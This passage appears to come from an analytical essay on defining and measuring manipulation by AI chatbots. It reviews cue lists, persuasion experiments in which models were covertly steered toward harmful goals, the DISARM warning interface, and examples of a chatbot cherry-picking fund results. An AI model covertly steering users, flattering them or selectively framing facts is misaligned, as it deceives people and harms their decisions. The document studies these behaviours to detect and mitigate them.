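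Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may imitate the manipulative writing in its internet training text without any reward for doing so. Developers also state incentives in prompts, for example by telling a model that user satisfaction is its primary metric. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested such statements in six tasks. In one of them, sorting an email inbox, the stated incentive made no difference, as the researchers had predicted. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the slope measuring its response to the incentive was −0.346 in one task, +0.181 in another and +0.019 in a third. The tasks score different behaviours, so the signs may not be comparable, but a stated incentive is still a poor guide to what a model will do.

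An auditor can test whether a system acts on its incentive without predicting how users would respond to other answers. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Kenton and others that defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The auditor could move the commission from Fund B to a rival fund, retrain the chatbot and see whether it switches from u1 to u2 ("lost money in 2"). A switch would be good evidence that the commission was influencing its answers. But a good tutor would also change her lessons if her pupils learned differently, so the test can show that a system is pursuing a goal but not that it is doing anything wrong.

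### Lists of manipulative techniques

A cue list is a list of techniques that count as manipulative wherever they appear. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists mechanisms that AI systems could use, including flattery, false authority, gaslighting, threats and scapegoating. It also gives the definition of manipulation that Akbulut and colleagues later based theirs on.

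They rank deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting as the riskiest of these mechanisms, and personalisation as the least risky, because an argument tailored to someone can still be a good one. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence about exercise and also shames a client about his body.

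A cue list can handle u5 ("Everyone is moving into Fund B, and you will regret missing it"), which was very hard to assess using the exploitation figure D. The sentence pressures the user to conform and suggests that she will miss out, so it contains at least one cue. Applying the list doesn't require working out how an error-free reader would interpret the sentence.

But many cues are defined partly by facts about the world. Akbulut and colleagues, who used eight cues from the list, define an appeal to fear as stimulating "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. In their finance studies, American and British participants chose between two funds, one that might lose about 2 percent in a bad year and one that might lose 25 percent or more. Suppose a chatbot warns, "You could lose a quarter of your money in a bad year." The warning is fair if it refers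 to the second fund but scaremongering if it refers to the first, so a judge who reads only that sentence can't tell whether it exaggerates the danger. Even if she knew it referred to the second fund, she would have to decide how much fear a 25 percent loss deserves before calling the user's reaction excessive.

The other definitions vary in how much they depend on the facts.

| Cue | What the definition asks for | Does it depend on the facts? |
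|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | Yes, on the size of the danger |
| False promise | Offering a reward that is highly unlikely to arrive | Yes, on the chance of getting it |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad traits to an out-group, or blaming it without sufficient justification | Partly, on who was responsible |
| False urgency or scarcity | Applying pressure by stressing a short timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity | No, despite the name |
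| Doubt in one's environment | Raising questions about information from people or institutions around the user | No |

The last two definitions could lead a judge to condemn good advice. If Fund B really closes to new investors on Friday, a chatbot that stresses the deadline could be found guilty of false urgency. If a user's neighbour has wrongly told her that the government guarantees the fund, a chatbot that corrects the mistake raises doubts about information from someone around her. Adding "without good reason" to both definitions would fix this, but then a judge would need the facts to apply them too.

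A cue list works better than other definitions without an alternative set or a reference, but partly because Akbulut and colleagues left out two cues that require a comparison. Both are in the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues: cherry-picking and reference-point framing, which means describing outcomes as gains or as losses. A judge can recognise cherry-picking only by thinking of what a fuller answer would have included, and reference-point framing only by thinking of the other description. None of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues do include appears in u1, so a chatbot that always described Fund B by its winning years would never be flagged.

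A longer list doesn't remove these problems. *CogManip* (2026) scores models on 15 strategies in multi-turn conversations across five categories of scenario, with a judgement rule for each strategy. A judge still has to assess the content to apply any rule that mentions exaggeration, fairness or relevance.

### Counting cues and measuring effects together

Akbulut and colleagues both counted cues and measured how far people moved, so their results bear on cue-based and effect-based definitions alike. The nine studies covered every combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

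1. In the control condition, people read information cards that favoured one side.
2. Under "non-explicit steering", they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
3. Under "explicit steering", the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular cues.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal, and participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between the two funds, and could later ask for professional advice and stake a small bonus on their strategy. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and riskier, and could ask to speak to an adviser or spend some of their bonus on a trial.

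The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. "Strengthened" means that someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and "flipped" means that someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. A dagger marks figures whose 95 percent interval includes 1.

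| Outcome | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04† | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79† |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20† | 1.16† | 1.07† | 1.05† |
| Commitment of money | 1.25† | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16† | 1.02† |

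The model was very persuasive about money, moderately persuasive about policy and hardly persuasive about health. In the health studies, people who talked to the model given only a goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards.

A language model acting as judge then looked for the eight cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the tested model's replies under explicit steering, which told the model to use the cues, and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Even so, the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy studies. People were less likely to move in the direction the model was steering them in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that maligned some group or cast doubt on the user's sources.

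These last results are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model might have appealed to fear and guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, which would make the appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little. The comparison between the two versions of the model is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But it covers only policy, because they had validated the judge only on that domain. Explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on one outcome in finance and one in health, but the researchers did not count the cues in those domains.

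The count also depends on who is judging. The language model agreed with expert labels on 95 percent of clear examples, but with two lay raters on only 57 percent of a set of difficult cases. When experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement scored 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the lay raters, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation is wrong even when it fails. If so, a cue-based definition remains defensible despite the finding that cues don't predict effects. An appeal to guilt that annoys the user is still an attempt to manipulate her. But a developer can't use a low cue count to show that a model is unlikely to influence people, which Akbulut and colleagues had seen as a possible use if the link between cues and outcomes had turned out strong.

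These results pose a different problem for an effect-based definition, because a ranking of domains by effect depends partly on the cards used as the reference. After explicit steering, 49 percent of the relevant participants strengthened their belief in the finance studies and 59 percent in health, yet the odds ratio in finance is over four times as large. It is larger because only 17 percent of the relevant participants strengthened their belief after reading the finance cards, compared with 58 percent after the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than analysts' views did.

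They also suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical side of investing. If so, part of the largest effect in the study came from learning. Learning can't explain all of it, since the model argued for the risky fund with some people and the stable fund with others, and they can't all have learned that theirs was the better choice. The odds ratio of 4.76 doesn't show how much of the shift came from learning.

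### Hidden goals

Definitions based on hidden goals depend on the system behind an answer rather than on the answer itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. If a company secretly tells its chatbot to sell Fund B, the chatbot manipulates users whenever it steers them toward that fund. It doesn't matter which other answers it could have given, or whether it works through content or tone.

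Smith and colleagues gave their chatbot a goal of this kind. They recruited 488 Americans, who each chose a topic they wanted advice on and exchanged seven to ten messages with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They prompted the model to steer participants towards something harmful without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, the model planned which tactic to use, if any, and which hidden incentive to serve.

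Half of the participants saw only an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that contained a manipulative tactic and let users look up the tactic and the incentive behind it. People who used DISARM moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than the others. All participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would also have put people off good advice.

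The labels came from the model's own plan because labelling replies by reading them did not work. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). People outside the company usually have neither the prompt nor the plan, so the definition is clearest in experiments where the researchers wrote the goal themselves.

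A covert-goal definition and a cue list can classify the same reply differently. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), whose chatbot Smith and colleagues adapted, the model received three randomly drawn tactics at each turn and could use one or none. A reply that uses no tactic but still serves the hidden goal can be manipulative under the covert-goal definition but not under a cue list. Conversely, if a chatbot openly earns commission and then says u5, only the cue list classifies the reply as manipulative, because the goal isn't hidden.

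With DISARM, the interface named the incentive after the first three replies, so the chatbot's goal was no longer hidden from anyone who read the explanation. People still moved a little towards that goal, though some of this movement may have happened before the warning. The definition may not cover any movement that came later, even though the chatbot kept using the same tactics.

The definition is least helpful when nobody gave the system a goal. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, users rate cheerful answers higher, and the chatbot learns to describe every fund by its winning years. No prompt mentions sales. Smith and colleagues accept that steering can come from training rather than instructions, so they would probably want to include such cases. But someone would then have to infer an objective from the chatbot's behaviour, by asking whether its answers serve that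 objective better than others it might have given. Formal definitions of intent make the same comparison, which requires a set of alternatives.

DISARM's interface also gave users a reference for comparison. An early version showed examples of how an assistant without the hidden incentive might have replied, and the final version ended with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. Users apparently need this comparison to understand what was wrong, even when the verdict doesn't depend on it.

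### Whether the user understands more

A good explanation and a clever manipulation can look alike, because both simplify, leave things out and emphasise selectively. A forum post, *how much can value learning be disentangled*, concludes that the only difference seems to be whether the person ends up with a better understanding of the situation. This standard allows persuasion that changes many minds, as long as people end up understanding more. It also ignores tone, except where tone gets in the way of understanding.

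Applying this definition requires deciding what the user should understand. Users who heard u1 and users who heard u2 will both pass a quiz on how often Fund B made money, since each sentence implies the other, but they still buy at rates of 0.60 and 0.40 respectively. A quiz on whether the record was good enough for someone with the user's taste for risk might distinguish the two groups, but grading it requires knowing how an error-free reader would answer.

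Better beliefs can also lead to a worse decision. A commenter on the post gave an example involving two slot machines, which works equally well with funds. A user expects Fund B to return 2 percent a year and Fund C to return 1 percent. The true figures are 0.67 and 0.5, so she is too optimistic about both but right that B is better. A chatbot now shows her B's true results, year after year, and nothing about C. If she gives her original expectation the weight of one year's results, then after *n* years that average 0.67 her estimate for B is

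(2 + 0.67*n*) / (1 + *n*)

After four years it is 0.93 percent, below the 1 percent she expects from C, so she buys C and earns 0.5 percent instead of 0.67. Everything the chatbot told her was true, and the total error in her two estimates fell from 1.83 points to 0.77. By most measures she understands the funds better than before, but that led her to make a worse choice.

The commenter would count this as manipulation if the chatbot did it on purpose. The exploitation figure might miss it, because an error-free reader who took the results at face value would also switch to C. The problem was the chatbot's choice of facts. If it had shown her the same number of typical years for both funds, her estimate for B would have stayed above her estimate for C throughout. We can see this only by comparing what it showed her with what it could have shown her.

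"Better" also needs a reference point. If it means better than before the conversation, u1 counts as an explanation for any user who had thought the fund lost money every other year, even though it still leaves her more willing to buy than the record justifies. If it means better than after some other answer, we again have to choose which answer to compare against.

The post raises the further difficulty that a system trained to produce understanding is trained to produce a particular state of mind, and we usually object to manipulators for doing just that. Another commenter replied that teachers also aim for a state of mind in their pupils and manage to measure understanding well enough. This seems right for arithmetic, where everyone agrees on what the pupil should end up believing, but less convincing for subjects where learning changes what people want. A third commenter observed that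 greater understanding tends to bring a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. This commenter welcomed those changes but understood why people with other values might not.

One could try to avoid the problem by building a system that supplies information and has no preference about what the user concludes. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews this idea and several other attempts to define manipulation, and finds none of them adequate. It argues that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices when the listener is confused and tries again, which means working towards a particular result in the listener's mind.

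The same post considers a stronger standard, based on what an imagined copy of the user would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions in which to reflect. A system that moves the real user towards those conclusions is giving counsel, and one that moves her away from them is manipulating her. This doesn't require a list of alternative answers or a division between content and tone. However, it relies entirely on the conclusions of a copy nobody can observe, and the post adds that it is unclear how to train a system to pursue such an abstract goal. The standard also doesn't take into account how the system influences the user. The friend who got a seriously ill man to hospital by not mentioning that the treatment was an injection would count as giving counsel if the man would have chosen the treatment after enough reflection.
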